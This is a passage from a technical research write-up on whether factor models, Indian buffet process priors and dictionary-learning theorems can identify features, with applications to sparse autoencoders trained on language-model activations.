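Rotation can greatly change how the factors are interpreted. Suppose factor 1 raises variables 1 and 2, and factor 2 raises variables 3 and 4, all with loadings of 1. Rotating by 45 degrees gives one factor that raises all four variables and another that raises variables 1 and 2 while lowering variables 3 and 4, with all loadings of size 1/√2. The first description has two unrelated groups of variables, while the second has a general factor and a contrast. Both give the same covariance, with variables 1 and 2 correlated, variables 3 and 4 correlated, and no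 correlation between the pairs. Rotating by smaller angles gives a continuous range of descriptions between these two. The three-object example is a special case of such a rotation, since after adding an empty column to the matrix of pairs, some rotation turns it into the four-feature matrix.

Theorems for these models therefore tend to concern the covariance. Pati, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2014), in *Posterior Contraction in Sparse Bayesian Factor Models for Massive Covariance Matrices*, assume that each factor affects at most s variables. For a bounded number of factors, they prove that the posterior for the covariance contracts in spectral norm at the rate

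c √(s log p / n) √(log n),

where c is the order of the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance. No method can beat this rate by more than the factor √(log n) over the whole class of covariances they consider. The number of variables enters only through its logarithm, so p can be far larger than n, the case that Li and colleagues left open for binary features. If c and s are of order log p, for instance, p can grow like exp(n^α) for any α below 1/5.

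None of this determines the loadings, and one of Pati and colleagues' assumptions makes them harder to recover. It requires the columns of B to be nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, which makes the nonzero eigenvalues of BB^T almost equal. When eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors can be rotated within their span without changing BB^T.

Gao and Zhou (2015), in *Rate-Optimal Posterior Contraction for Sparse PCA*, get closer to individual directions by assuming that the columns of B are perpendicular. Their posterior contracts around the subspace spanned by the columns at the best possible rate, and recovers the number of columns. The subspace alone does not determine the features, because rotating the columns within it leaves it unchanged. But if the columns also differ in length, each is an eigenvector with its own eigenvalue, and the covariance determines its direction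 up to sign. By a standard perturbation bound, the error in the direction is at most of the order of the error in the covariance divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. An overcomplete dictionary cannot satisfy the perpendicularity assumption, because it has more atoms than dimensions.

### Zero patterns and anchor variables

Another way to fix the rotation is to require certain loadings to be zero. *A Bayesian sparse factor model with adaptive posterior concentration* (Ohn, Lin and Kim, 2023) describes a common choice, in which the top of B is lower triangular with a positive diagonal, so the first variable loads only on factor 1, the second only on factors 1 and 2, and so on.

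If the noise variance is known, this determines every loading in turn. The first variable's variance minus the noise variance is the square of its only loading. Its covariance with any other variable then gives that variable's loading on factor 1. After subtracting the contribution of factor 1, the same steps applied to the second variable give the loadings on factor 2.

But some rotation brings almost any B into triangular form, so the constraint cannot be tested against the data. It selects one of many descriptions without showing that it is the real one. If variables 1 and 3 come first in the four-variable example, the constraint always gives the two separate groups, even if the general factor and the contrast generated the data. Ohn and colleagues also note that the posterior can depend on the order in which the analyst lists the variables. Their alternative is to sample without the constraint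 and rotate the samples into a common position afterwards. This makes the samples comparable, but they could all share the wrong rotation.

An anchor variable, the real-valued counterpart of a pure object, loads on exactly one factor. If an analyst knows one anchor for each factor and the noise variance, each anchor's variance gives the size of its loading, and its covariances with the other variables give their loadings on that factor. Only the sign of each factor remains undetermined.

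More generally, a known pattern of zeros fixes factor k up to sign if the variables that do not load on factor k have loadings of rank K − 1 on the other K − 1 factors. No combination of the other factors then cancels on all of these variables, so mixing other factors into factor k would give at least one of the variables a nonzero loading where the pattern has a zero. The pattern is enough if this condition holds for every factor, which requires at least K − 1 variables that do not load on each one.

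Both conditions require outside knowledge. In the binary model, we can determine from ZZ^T whether there are pure objects. Here we can't determine from the covariance whether there are anchors, since the two groups in the four-variable example have anchors while the equivalent general factor and contrast have none. Looking for the sparsest description resolves that example, but not all others. The table shows two sets of loadings that differ by a rotation.

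| Variable | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1/√2, 1/√2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1/√2, −1/√2) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (0, √2) |

Each description has two zeros, and each zero pattern would fix the rotation if we knew it was correct. The anchor variables differ between the patterns, and we cannot tell from any amount of data which pattern is correct.

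Ma and Liu (2021) show in *On Posterior Consistency of Bayesian Factor Models in High Dimensions* that the posterior can recover the loadings themselves consistently, given the true noise variances and the true positions of the nonzero loadings. But those positions are most of what an analyst looking for features would want to find out.

Even then, the usual assumption of normally distributed factors may not be enough to determine the size of the loadings. Ma and Liu simulated 100 samples of 1,956 variables with five factors, about 500 variables loading on each factor, and a true value of 1 for every nonzero loading. The posterior values of one such loading settled around 2.5 under a fairly tight prior and around 4,000 under a very diffuse one. The data depend on products of factor values and loadings, so larger loadings can compensate for smaller factor values. Assuming that factor values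 have variance 1 limits this, but when there are no more samples than nonzero loadings per factor, a diffuse prior on the loadings outweighs that assumption. To prevent this, Ma and Liu require each factor's values to have a mean square of exactly 1 across the samples and to be uncorrelated with the other factors' values.

In these simulations, the column directions stayed close to the true ones even when the lengths were wrong. However, the algorithm started from the true loadings, and Ma and Liu say that their basic sampler can explore only the neighbourhood of its starting point. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about whether a search from elsewhere would find the right rotation.

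These ambiguities all depend on the factors being normally distributed. A code that is mostly zero does have preferred axes, and theorems about dictionary learning rely on this.

### Why the Indian buffet process finds too many features

A posterior can estimate the covariance well and still get the number of features wrong. Chen and colleagues found that both the IBP and its tree-structured version overestimated the number, because many inferred features belonged to only a few objects. They therefore counted only features that at least five objects had. The table gives the average count for 120 objects in their second simulation, where the true number was nine.

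| Samples | IBP | Correct tree | Wrong tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| 60 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The counts were still too high after Chen and colleagues removed the smallest features, so tiny features did not account for all of the excess. More samples helped, but going from 30 to 60 made much less difference than going from 15 to 30.

Li and colleagues' simulations suggest that the surplus features may be small ones, each belonging to a single object. For 150 objects and 100 samples, the errors in ZZ^T were consistent with 30 exact runs and ten with an error of 1. The number of features exceeded the true value by 0.25 on average, with the same standard deviation as the error. Adding a feature that belongs to one object raises one diagonal entry of ZZ^T by 1, a spectral error of exactly 1, so one such feature in each of the ten inexact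 runs would explain both the errors and the excess in the number of features.

The IBP prior does little to discourage these features. Giving one particular object a private feature multiplies the prior probability by (K + 1)/(p(H_p + 1)), counting all column orders as one. This factor is small, but any of the p objects could have the extra feature, so the matrices with one surplus private feature together have about (K + 1)/(H_p + 1) times the prior probability of the original matrix. For ten features and 150 objects, this ratio is 1.7. One surplus feature is therefore more likely than none under the prior, and all the evidence against it has to come from the samples.

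Chen and colleagues compare the overcounting to a theorem about mixture models, which sort observations into an unknown number of clusters. Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison proved that under two popular priors, the Dirichlet process and the Pitman–Yor process, the posterior does not concentrate on the true number of clusters. The arithmetic is similar. With n observations, there are n ways to move one observation into its own cluster, and each multiplies the prior probability by roughly 1/n. The new cluster fits its single observation reasonably well, so the total probability of an extra cluster does not vanish.

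The mixture theorem does not carry over directly to binary features. In a mixture, each new observation could form a spurious cluster, whereas in Li and colleagues' model with a fixed set of objects, new samples are further measurements of the same objects and so provide more evidence against a surplus private feature. Once the posterior concentrates on the exact similarity matrix, as in their theorem, it rules out adding a private feature to the true feature matrix. Ambiguity like that in the three-object example, where three and four features fit equally well, can remain.

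### Priors that control the number of features

One response is to use a prior that bounds the expected number of features, however many objects are added. In *The convergent Indian buffet process*, Ohn (2022) draws the number of features from a Poisson distribution with a fixed mean γ, then draws a frequency for each feature and assigns the feature to objects at that frequency. The expected number of features that appear in the data rises towards γ but never exceeds it, whereas under the ordinary IBP it grows without limit.

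Ohn compared the two priors on a sparse factor model with four true factors, 50 samples and between 50 and 300 variables. The two-parameter version of the ordinary IBP overestimated the number of factors, and the error grew with the number of variables. The convergent prior stayed accurate. But in Ohn's settings, the mean number of factors under the convergent prior was about one, while under the ordinary prior it was about 18 for 50 variables and 34 for 300. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the new construction with that of a much lower prior mean. Ohn does not prove that the posterior recovers the true number of factors.

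Ohn, Lin and Kim do prove such a result for sparse factor models, with a prior that penalises factors more heavily. Let ω be the number of variables with any nonzero loading and ξ the number of factors. The prior probability of a given pair of values is proportional to

exp(−A ω ξ log max(p, n)),

where A sets the strength of the penalty. In their simulations, A was 0.1 and there were 1,000 variables. With 30 active variables, each additional factor then makes the prior probability a billion times smaller. Under the IBP, by comparison, a private feature cost almost nothing once all the places to put it were counted.

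Their theorem has several conditions. The true number of factors, r, must be at most half the number of variables. With λ an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance and s one on the number of active variables, λ may grow no faster than s, and the quantity

λ √(s r log max(p, n) / n)

must tend to zero. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of BB^T must also exceed a large enough multiple of this quantity, and each active variable must have sufficiently strong loadings. For any δ above zero, a large enough A then makes the posterior probability that the number of factors lies between r and (1 + δ)r tend to 1. The prior does not need to know the true sparsity or the noise variance, as earlier consistent methods did.

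This allows some overcounting. With 10,000 factors and δ = 0.01, there could be 100 extra. The posterior recovers r exactly if r grows no faster than log max(p, n)/log n. When the number of variables, p, is at most a fixed power of the number of samples, n, that ratio is bounded, so exact recovery is guaranteed only for a bounded number of factors.

Some form of the requirement on the smallest eigenvalue is unavoidable. Ohn and colleagues show that when this eigenvalue is below a certain multiple of λ√(s log(p/s)/n), every method of counting factors has at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong for some covariance in their class. Their result for estimating the covariance needs no such requirement, because leaving out a very weak factor barely changes the covariance. A monitor for a rare or weak feature would need the count to be right in the very cases where the feature has the least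 effect on the covariance.

In nine simulated scenarios with 100 samples, one to five factors and 10 to 50 active variables, the posterior concentrated on the correct number of factors each time. The two-parameter IBP's estimates depended heavily on a setting that controls the number of factors. They were too high at larger values of this setting, and at the smallest value they were correct in some cases and far too low in others.

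Counting factors in this way means finding the rank of BB^T, which cannot exceed the number of variables. An overcomplete dictionary has more features than variables, so even a correct rank would not give the number of features. In the three-object example, too, ZZ^T has rank three whether there are three features or four.

Where such results do not apply, proving that a posterior does not overcount factors can be difficult even for ordinary factor models. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, start with a fixed number of candidate columns and use a prior that can set columns to zero or make several identical. In simulations with 500 samples, their method estimated the correct number of factors, which was five for 50 variables and ten for 100. The multiplicative gamma process, a standard alternative,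 estimated 13 and 22.

They prove that if the noise variances are known, the posterior probability of too few factors tends to zero. This follows from their contraction theorem because a covariance with too few factors differs from the true one by at least a fixed amount, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the true BB^T. Whether the probability of too many factors also tends to zero remains open (their Conjecture 9.4).

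The usual proof would need every model with too many factors to differ from the truth by some minimum amount. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya give two counterexamples. If the noise variances are free, one can add a factor that loads on a single variable and reduce that variable's noise variance by the same amount. This leaves the covariance unchanged, so the data cannot distinguish the extra factor from noise. If the noise variances are known, one can add a factor with a single tiny loading, which changes the covariance by an arbitrarily small amount. For a variable with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the others, a surplus loading of 0.1 lowers the expected log-likelihood by only about 0.000025 per sample, so a total difference of 1 would take about 40,000 samples.

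The second counterexample rules out this method of proof but does not disprove the conjecture, because a prior can still make surplus factors improbable. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya suggest excluding loadings close to zero, but they could not determine whether this would remove every problematic case. They also sketch a more delicate calculation in which the posterior odds of a surplus factor with s nonzero loadings fall roughly like n^(−(s+1)/2), up to logarithmic factors. This would be enough to prove the conjecture, but making the calculation rigorous is still an open problem.

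## Fitting neural activations into the theorem

Li and colleagues' theorem concerns a table with objects on one side and samples on the other. They treat patients as objects and proteins as samples, but note that other applications might reverse these roles. Activations also form a table, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and either the tokens or the coordinates can be the objects. This choice determines which parts of the equation x = Dz + ε must satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

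*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* provides a real case with all the sizes we need. Its SAEs have a dictionary of K = 4,096 atoms, with k = 40 active at a time. They were trained on activations of width d = 768 for T = 512 million tokens, taken from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

| | Tokens as objects | Coordinates as objects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects (p) | 512 million | 768 |
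| Number of samples (n) | 768 | 512 million |
| Binary matrix Z | codes | dictionary |
| Gaussian matrix A | dictionary | codes |
| Meaning of s | most tokens with one feature | most coordinates in one atom |
| Meaning of q | most features on one token | most atoms using one coordinate |
| p(log p)², which must be far below n | 206 billion | 34,000 |

### Tokens as objects

If tokens are the objects, each row of Z lists the features of one token, and each row of A is an atom. The sparsity conditions then apply to the codes, as they should for an SAE. The limit q on features per object is k, which is constant at 40.

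The other conditions of Remark 2, the paper's main result, fail by orders of magnitude. Remark 2 requires T(log T)² to be far below d, but T(log T)² is about 206 billion and d is 768. It also requires each feature to be active on at most about log T tokens, which is about 20. With 4,096 features and k = 40 active on each token, the average feature is active on 5 million tokens. Reducing that average to 20 with the same k would require a dictionary of about a billion features.

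Collecting more text doesn't help, because a feature that marks French, if 1% of tokens are French, will still be active on about 1% of tokens in a larger corpus. Even the theorem's basic definition of sparsity requires the ratio s/T to tend to zero, which won't happen unless the dictionary grows along with the corpus. Even ignoring this requirement, substituting the sizes into the general rate gives an error bound at least 23,000 times the norm of the true similarity matrix, if the unspecified constant is 1. Reporting no features at all would give an error equal to that norm.

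Recovery may still be possible, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary. The proof relies on the sample covariance, which here is a T-by-T matrix of rank at most 768, while the true similarity matrix can have rank 4,096. But the activations may contain information that this comparison leaves out and that a different proof might be able to use. Specifying which 40 of 4,096 features are active takes about 320 bits, and each token provides 768 real numbers. All tokens also share one dictionary, so more tokens can improve the estimates of its atoms.

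### Coordinates as objects

If coordinates are the objects, each column of Z is an atom and A contains the codes. The 512 million tokens are then plenty of data, at about 15,000 times d(log d)². The rate in Remark 2 is about 0.008, so the posterior would concentrate on the exact similarity matrix unless the unspecified constant were above about 120.

However, the model no longer resembles an SAE. The entries of A are independent normal variables, so every feature has a nonzero weight on every token. The sparsity conditions apply to the dictionary instead of the codes, and an atom may use only about log d (roughly seven) of the 768 coordinates.

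Under Remark 2, K can also grow only as fast as d/(s log d). Ignoring constants, this allows about 116 atoms if each uses one coordinate, and about 17 if each uses seven. A larger constant would allow more atoms at a given width, but K/d must still tend to zero as the width grows, so the dictionary cannot remain overcomplete.

The less strict general theorem allows more atoms than coordinates if there are enough tokens. Suppose each of the 4,096 atoms uses seven coordinates, spread as evenly as possible. The rate is then about 5, and it would take about 13 billion tokens to bring it down to 1. But the result would concern the 768-by-768 similarity matrix of the coordinates, which may not determine the atoms. The pure-object condition cannot be used to identify them here, because each atom would need a coordinate of its own and there are more atoms than coordinates.

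### Sparsity over coordinates depends on the axes

Treating coordinates as objects also makes the result depend on the choice of axes. If R is a rotation, then

Rx = (RD)z + Rε.

Rotation leaves the code z unchanged but changes the atoms. An atom along a single axis has two nonzero entries after a 45-degree rotation in a plane containing that axis, and 768 after a typical rotation of the whole space. A dictionary can therefore satisfy the sparsity condition in one set of axes and violate it in another. When tokens are the objects, rotation makes no difference, because the codes stay the same and a Gaussian dictionary has the same distribution in all axes.

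A transformer's computation leaves these axes largely arbitrary. Its layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that adjusting the adjacent weights can compensate for a rotation of this stream, so the network still computes the same function. Normalisation layers are an exception where they scale each coordinate separately. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves for an idealised class of networks that a typical change of basis preserves the function but leaves no coordinate of the original network matched to any single coordinate of the new one.

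McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random starting points in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant would, but a single fitted rotation almost restored its accuracy. McCann concludes that the models' axes differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. The evidence for uniformity is the rotation's distance from the identity and its eigenvalues, but both would be much the same for a random reordering of the coordinates. Reordering would preserve sparsity over coordinates, so these two measurements do not show that a sparse dictionary in one model would be dense in another.

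The axes are not completely arbitrary after training. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) describes earlier findings that some coordinates develop unusual statistics, although the residual stream has no preferred axes before training. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Having a few unusual coordinates is still far from having a dictionary in which every atom uses about seven coordinates.

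### A hundred probe tokens

The theorem's size requirement is easier to meet for a small set of chosen tokens. Suppose a researcher takes 100 tokens from a layer of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3. With tokens as objects, T(log T)² is about 2,100, roughly a sixth of the width. Sparsity matters even for this small set, because Chen and colleagues' earlier theorem would need the width to be well above T³, which is a million. In Pythia-160M, T(log T)² reaches the width of 768 at about 50 tokens.

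The probe tokens must also have very few features. Ignoring constants, Remark 2 allows about 22 ones in the whole matrix. Suppose there are five features, each on a different group of four tokens, and the other 80 tokens have none. The norm of the similarity matrix is then 4 and the rate is about 0.36, so the theorem would indicate exact recovery if its constant were below about 2.8.

But a much simpler method gets the answer without a prior or a posterior. Dividing the dot product of each pair of activations by the width d gives the tokens' scaled Gram matrix, which is also the sample covariance from the proof. Its expected value is ZZ^T + I, so an entry for two different tokens averages 1 if they share a feature and 0 if they don't. The standard deviation is at most about 0.02, so rounding each entry to the nearest whole number would almost certainly give the right answer for every pair.

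The researcher learns from this, for example, that tokens 3, 17, 42 and 90 share something that the others lack, but not what the shared property is or which other tokens would have it. The researcher can also estimate the atom's direction by averaging the four activations. Under the model, this average has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the true atom.

The method fails if the tokens have as many features as an SAE usually assigns. With 40 features on each token, the standard deviation of a Gram entry is at least 0.37, and rounding would give the wrong value for more than one in six of the pairs that share no features. The theorem's rate would be at least 1.2 times the norm of the similarity matrix, so it wouldn't guarantee anything useful either.

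### What happens as the width grows

When tokens are the objects, the width d is the sample size. By the law of large numbers, the scaled Gram matrix for a fixed set of tokens converges to ZZ^T + I as d grows. Recovery of the similarity matrix remains consistent if the number of tokens T also grows, as long as T(log T)² becomes negligible compared with d and the sparsity conditions continue to hold.

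We cannot recover the atoms consistently from a fixed set of tokens. A wider layer adds coordinates to the Gram matrix but also to every atom. In the example with four tokens per feature, the cosine similarity of the estimated direction stays at about 0.89 at any width. Improving it requires more tokens with that feature, but under Remark 2 their number can grow only logarithmically with T.

A trained model also has a fixed number of coordinates, so it is impossible to collect more. A wider model is a different network and may have more features on each token. The theorem allows the true matrix to change with the sample size, but only if it still meets the sparsity conditions. If the number of features on the probe tokens grows too quickly with width, the guarantee no longer holds.

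If the coordinates are the objects, a wider layer has more objects, which makes the problem harder. Increasing the width from 768 to 12,288 raises d(log d)² from about 34,000 to 1.1 million. That is still a modest number of tokens, so the posterior can remain consistent for the coordinates' similarity matrix if the number of tokens grows fast enough. But Remark 2 allows fewer atoms per coordinate as the width grows, and the Pythia dictionary has more than five per coordinate. Neither assignment therefore implies that a wider layer makes an overcomplete dictionary with sparse codes recoverable.

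### Binary presence, Gaussian loadings and equal noise

The theorem also assumes that the entries of Z are 0 or 1. With tokens as objects, this means that each feature is either absent from a token or present at full strength. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested this restriction in SAEs and similar networks by forcing each feature's weight on a token to be 0 or 1. Reconstruction got worse, and substituting the reconstructions into the language model harmed its predictions more than with ordinary weights. The average feature became easier to interpret, but more features fired extremely often and had no clear meaning. In one layer of a small model, SmolLM2-135M, the most frequent binary feature was active on over half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature exceeded 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information formerly carried by low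 weights had moved into these features. If so, making the codes fit the theorem's binary assumption makes them fit its sparsity assumption less well.

If the coordinates are treated as objects, the atoms must be binary. Binary atoms have no negative entries, so no two can point in opposite directions. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* cites a finding that trained dictionaries often contain nearly opposite atoms.

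When coordinates are the objects, the Gaussian assumption makes the codes dense, whereas the average Pythia feature is inactive on 99% of tokens. When tokens are the objects, the assumption requires the coordinates to behave like independent draws from the same distribution. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that a single layer's contributions to Llama's residual stream cluster around 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. The coordinates may therefore provide far fewer than 4,096 independent samples, although a few very common features could also concentrate the variance this way.

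Massive activations are a clearer violation. These are entries of the activation vector that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found them on all tokens in the Pythia models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them in Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B to a few coordinates on particular tokens, where they persist through most layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance there, while other models need hundreds of directions.

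This would matter even for the 100 probe tokens. Suppose one coordinate has a value of 100 on every token, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate adds 10,000 to every dot product, or 0.81 after dividing by the width of 12,288. A shared feature adds 1, so almost every pair of tokens would appear to share one. A researcher could remove or rescale the coordinate first, but the theorem includes no rule for choosing which coordinates to treat this way.

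Finally, the noise must be independent and have the same variance in every entry. An SAE's reconstruction error is the nearest available measurement of this noise, but it also includes the SAE's own mistakes. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) examined the reconstruction errors of GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, on clinical text. The errors contained substantial linear structure that a dictionary could have represented, and independent noise would not have such structure.

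The theorem also sets the noise variance equal to the variance each feature contributes. With 40 active features, noise would then make up about 2.4% of an activation's average squared length. The standard Pythia SAE in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* left about 17% unexplained. If all of that were noise, each active feature would contribute only about an eighth as much variance as the noise. Giving each coordinate its own noise variance would be more realistic, but with coordinates as objects, a feature confined to one coordinate would again be indistinguishable from noise, which is the problem Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya identified.

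## When sparse codes determine the dictionary

The model behind an SAE differs from the one in Li and colleagues' theorem. Only the codes are sparse. The dictionary is overcomplete, and each atom can be nonzero in all d coordinates. Under this model, the data can determine individual atoms, which the covariance alone could not.

### Two lines in a plane

Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular atoms in a plane, and each token uses one of them at random, with a normally distributed weight of variance 2. The tokens lie on two lines, one along each atom. Their covariance is the identity matrix, the same as for a round cloud of points with independent standard normal coordinates, so the covariance alone can't identify the lines.

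The fourth moment does. Take the coordinate of each token along a direction at angle θ to the first atom. The average square of this coordinate is 1 at every angle, but the average fourth power is

6 − 3 sin²(2θ).

The fourth moment is 6 along either atom and 3 halfway between them, whereas for the round cloud it is 3 in every direction. An analyst can therefore find the atoms by looking for the directions with the largest fourth moment. If the atoms are not perpendicular, the analyst can make them so by rescaling the data until its covariance is the identity, then undo the rescaling.

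Independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals, relies on this idea. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that the data determine the components' directions if there are as many independent components as dimensions and at most one component is normally distributed. Factor models with normal factors violate the last condition, which is why rotation was a problem there.

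Not every point has to lie on the lines. Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, plot 1,000 points from two atoms about 46 degrees apart. In one data set, each point uses exactly one atom. In the other, each atom is active independently with probability 0.2, so some points use both and fall off the lines. In both cases, with enough data, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the average L1 norm of the codes, so no small change to the atoms lowers that average.

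If each token used one of three atoms in the plane, the points would lie on three lines, so sparse codes can reveal more atoms than there are dimensions. But if each token used two of the three, the points would fill the plane and the lines would disappear, so the number of atoms active per token has to be small relative to the number of dimensions.

### Uniqueness without noise

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a general version of this for noiseless data. They assume that two different codes with at most k active atoms never produce the same activation. This "spark condition" holds when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Without it, knowing the dictionary would not always be enough to determine an activation's sparse code.

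The proof is short for k = 1. Suppose K tokens are each a multiple of a different atom, and another dictionary with K columns also reconstructs each token from one column. Every true atom is then a multiple of some column of the other dictionary. Two atoms cannot share a column, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. The dictionaries therefore contain the same atoms, up to order and scale.

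For larger k, each token gives only one point in the subspace that its k atoms span, so the proof uses many tokens for each set of k atoms. Because the other dictionary has finitely many sets of k columns, with enough tokens at least k that share a set of atoms must also share a set of columns. Those atoms and columns then span the same subspace. Once this holds for every set of k atoms, a combinatorial lemma shows that the individual atoms must match too.

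By this result, a dictionary of K atoms that reconstructs all the tokens exactly, with at most k active atoms on each, must be the true one, whatever the training method. The difficulty is that Hillar and Sommer's random construction uses k + 1 tokens from every possible set of k atoms, or (k + 1) × C(K, k) in total. For the Pythia SAE, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, that is about 10^98 tokens.

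*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) shows that far fewer tokens are enough when there are no more atoms than dimensions. Suppose there are three atoms in three dimensions and each token uses two of them. The tokens then lie on three planes, and finding the planes is enough to find the atoms, because each atom lies on the line where two planes meet. Four tokens on one plane identify it if no two of them are parallel. A dictionary without that plane would have to cover the four tokens with three other planes, but each of those crosses the original plane in a line and so contains at most one of the tokens, which leaves at least one uncovered.

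Whether tokens determine the dictionary depends on how they are distributed across the planes as well as how many there are. Cohen and Gillis construct nine tokens, three on each plane, that fit two different dictionaries. Nine tokens split four, three and two do determine the dictionary, provided the smaller groups lie off the planes already found.

For K atoms with k active in each token, Cohen and Gillis's simplest condition requires ⌊K(K − 2)/(K − k)⌋ + 1 tokens in general position in each subspace spanned by all but one of the atoms. For 768 atoms in 768 dimensions with 40 active, that is 809 tokens per subspace. Each token lies in at least 728 of these subspaces, so little more than 850 tokens in total could be enough if they are spread evenly. The argument fails for overcomplete dictionaries because all but one of the atoms will usually span the whole space, so there is no smaller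 subspace to find. Cohen and Gillis leave that case and the effect of noise to future work.

### Noise and an unknown number of atoms

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the uniqueness theorem to noisy data. Suppose a learned dictionary, with at most k active atoms per token, reproduces the noiseless part of every activation to within ε. If ε is small enough and the true codes are varied enough, then after reordering and rescaling, each learned atom is within C₁ε of a true one, and the learned codes are also close to the true codes. The constant C₁ depends on the true dictionary and codes but not on ε.

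They also show that the data need not contain every combination of atoms. It is enough that every atom appears in the same number of the combinations that occur, and that the combinations containing an atom have only that atom in common. For example, 4,096 atoms can be arranged in a 64-by-64 grid. If 64 atoms are active at a time, the grid's 64 rows and 64 columns are enough combinations, because each atom is the only one that its row and column share. However, the proof still needs more than (k − 1) × C(K, k) tokens from each combination. In small simulations, the key step of the proof usually worked with a small fraction of that number.

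The theorem also applies when the number of features is unknown. If an analyst fits m extra atoms, the result still contains at least K − (r − 1)m of the true atoms, as long as m is less than K/(r − 1). In the grid example r is 2, so with ten extra atoms, at most ten true ones could be missing from the result.

In principle, someone could use these conditions to check whether a proposed dictionary is unique up to noise. But checking the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every dictionary.

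### Coherence and the limit of 15 active atoms

Theorists therefore often use conditions that are easier to check. The coherence μ of a dictionary with unit-length atoms is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular and 1 if two are parallel.

An overcomplete dictionary cannot have zero coherence. The matrix D^T D contains the inner products of all pairs of atoms. Its eigenvalues add up to K, and at most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least K²/d. This is also the sum of the squares of all the entries. The diagonal contributes K, which leaves at least K(K − d)/d for the K(K − 1) other entries. The largest of these must be at least as large as their root mean square, so

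μ ≥ √((K − d) / (d(K − 1))).

For d = 768 and K = 4,096, the coherence is at least 0.0325.

The restricted isometry property measures how well small groups of atoms behave. The constant δ_k is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k active atoms. If δ_k is small, such codes produce activations of nearly the same length as the code. If δ_2k is below 1, no nonzero combination of 2k atoms cancels out, so the spark condition holds.

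Computing δ_k exactly would mean checking every group of k atoms, but δ_k is at most (k − 1)μ, so the spark condition must hold if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. With the lowest possible coherence at this size, 0.0325, this guarantees the condition for up to 15 active atoms, while the Pythia SAE uses 40. The limit of 15 is optimistic, because a random dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.19, which lowers the limit to two or three.

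*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) uses coherence in a theorem about a loss similar to that of an SAE with an L1 penalty. The main difference is that this loss uses the best possible code for each token instead of an encoder's output. Under the theorem's conditions, with a number of tokens of order dK³, the loss very probably has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. This minimum can get closer to the true dictionary as the noise and the penalty shrink. The theorem does not rule out local minima elsewhere.

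It also tolerates some outliers, tokens that do not follow the model at all. In one version of the result, the outliers' total squared length can be at most about r²/(4K) times that of the other tokens, where r is the allowed distance from the true dictionary. Since r is at most 0.15, this limit is at most about one in 700,000 for K = 4,096 atoms. The tokens with massive activations in some language models could exceed it on their own.

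The coherence conditions are strict too. One requires that the absolute inner products between any atom and any k others add up to at most 1/4, which limits a dictionary of the Pythia SAE's size to seven active atoms. Another requires a measure of the codes' shape, which can't exceed 1, to be larger than a quantity that is at least 9 at this size, even with one active atom, so the theorem doesn't apply to any dictionary with these dimensions. With the same ratio of atoms to dimensions, the width would have to exceed 60,000 for the theorem to cover even one active atom. Gribonval and colleagues suspect that the limit on overcompleteness comes from their proof's use of coherence rather than from the problem itself.

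### What changes for typical codes

A coherence bound has to allow for the worst possible combination of atoms. Suppose an atom is active along with 40 others, all with weight 1, and each of the others has an inner product of ±0.0325 with it. If all the inner products have the same sign, the other atoms shift a reading along the atom's direction by 1.3, more than the atom's own contribution. If the signs are random, the other atoms' contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √40 × 0.0325, or about 0.21.

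Wu and Yu show how much this can matter when the codes are random and there is no noise. For dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the average L1 norm with up to order 1/μ² active atoms, where μ is the coherence, but generally not beyond that order. An earlier result for overcomplete dictionaries reached only order 1/μ. At a coherence of 0.0325, 1/μ is about 31 and 1/μ² is about 950. Wu and Yu's result needs on the order of K log K tokens and does not cover overcomplete dictionaries.

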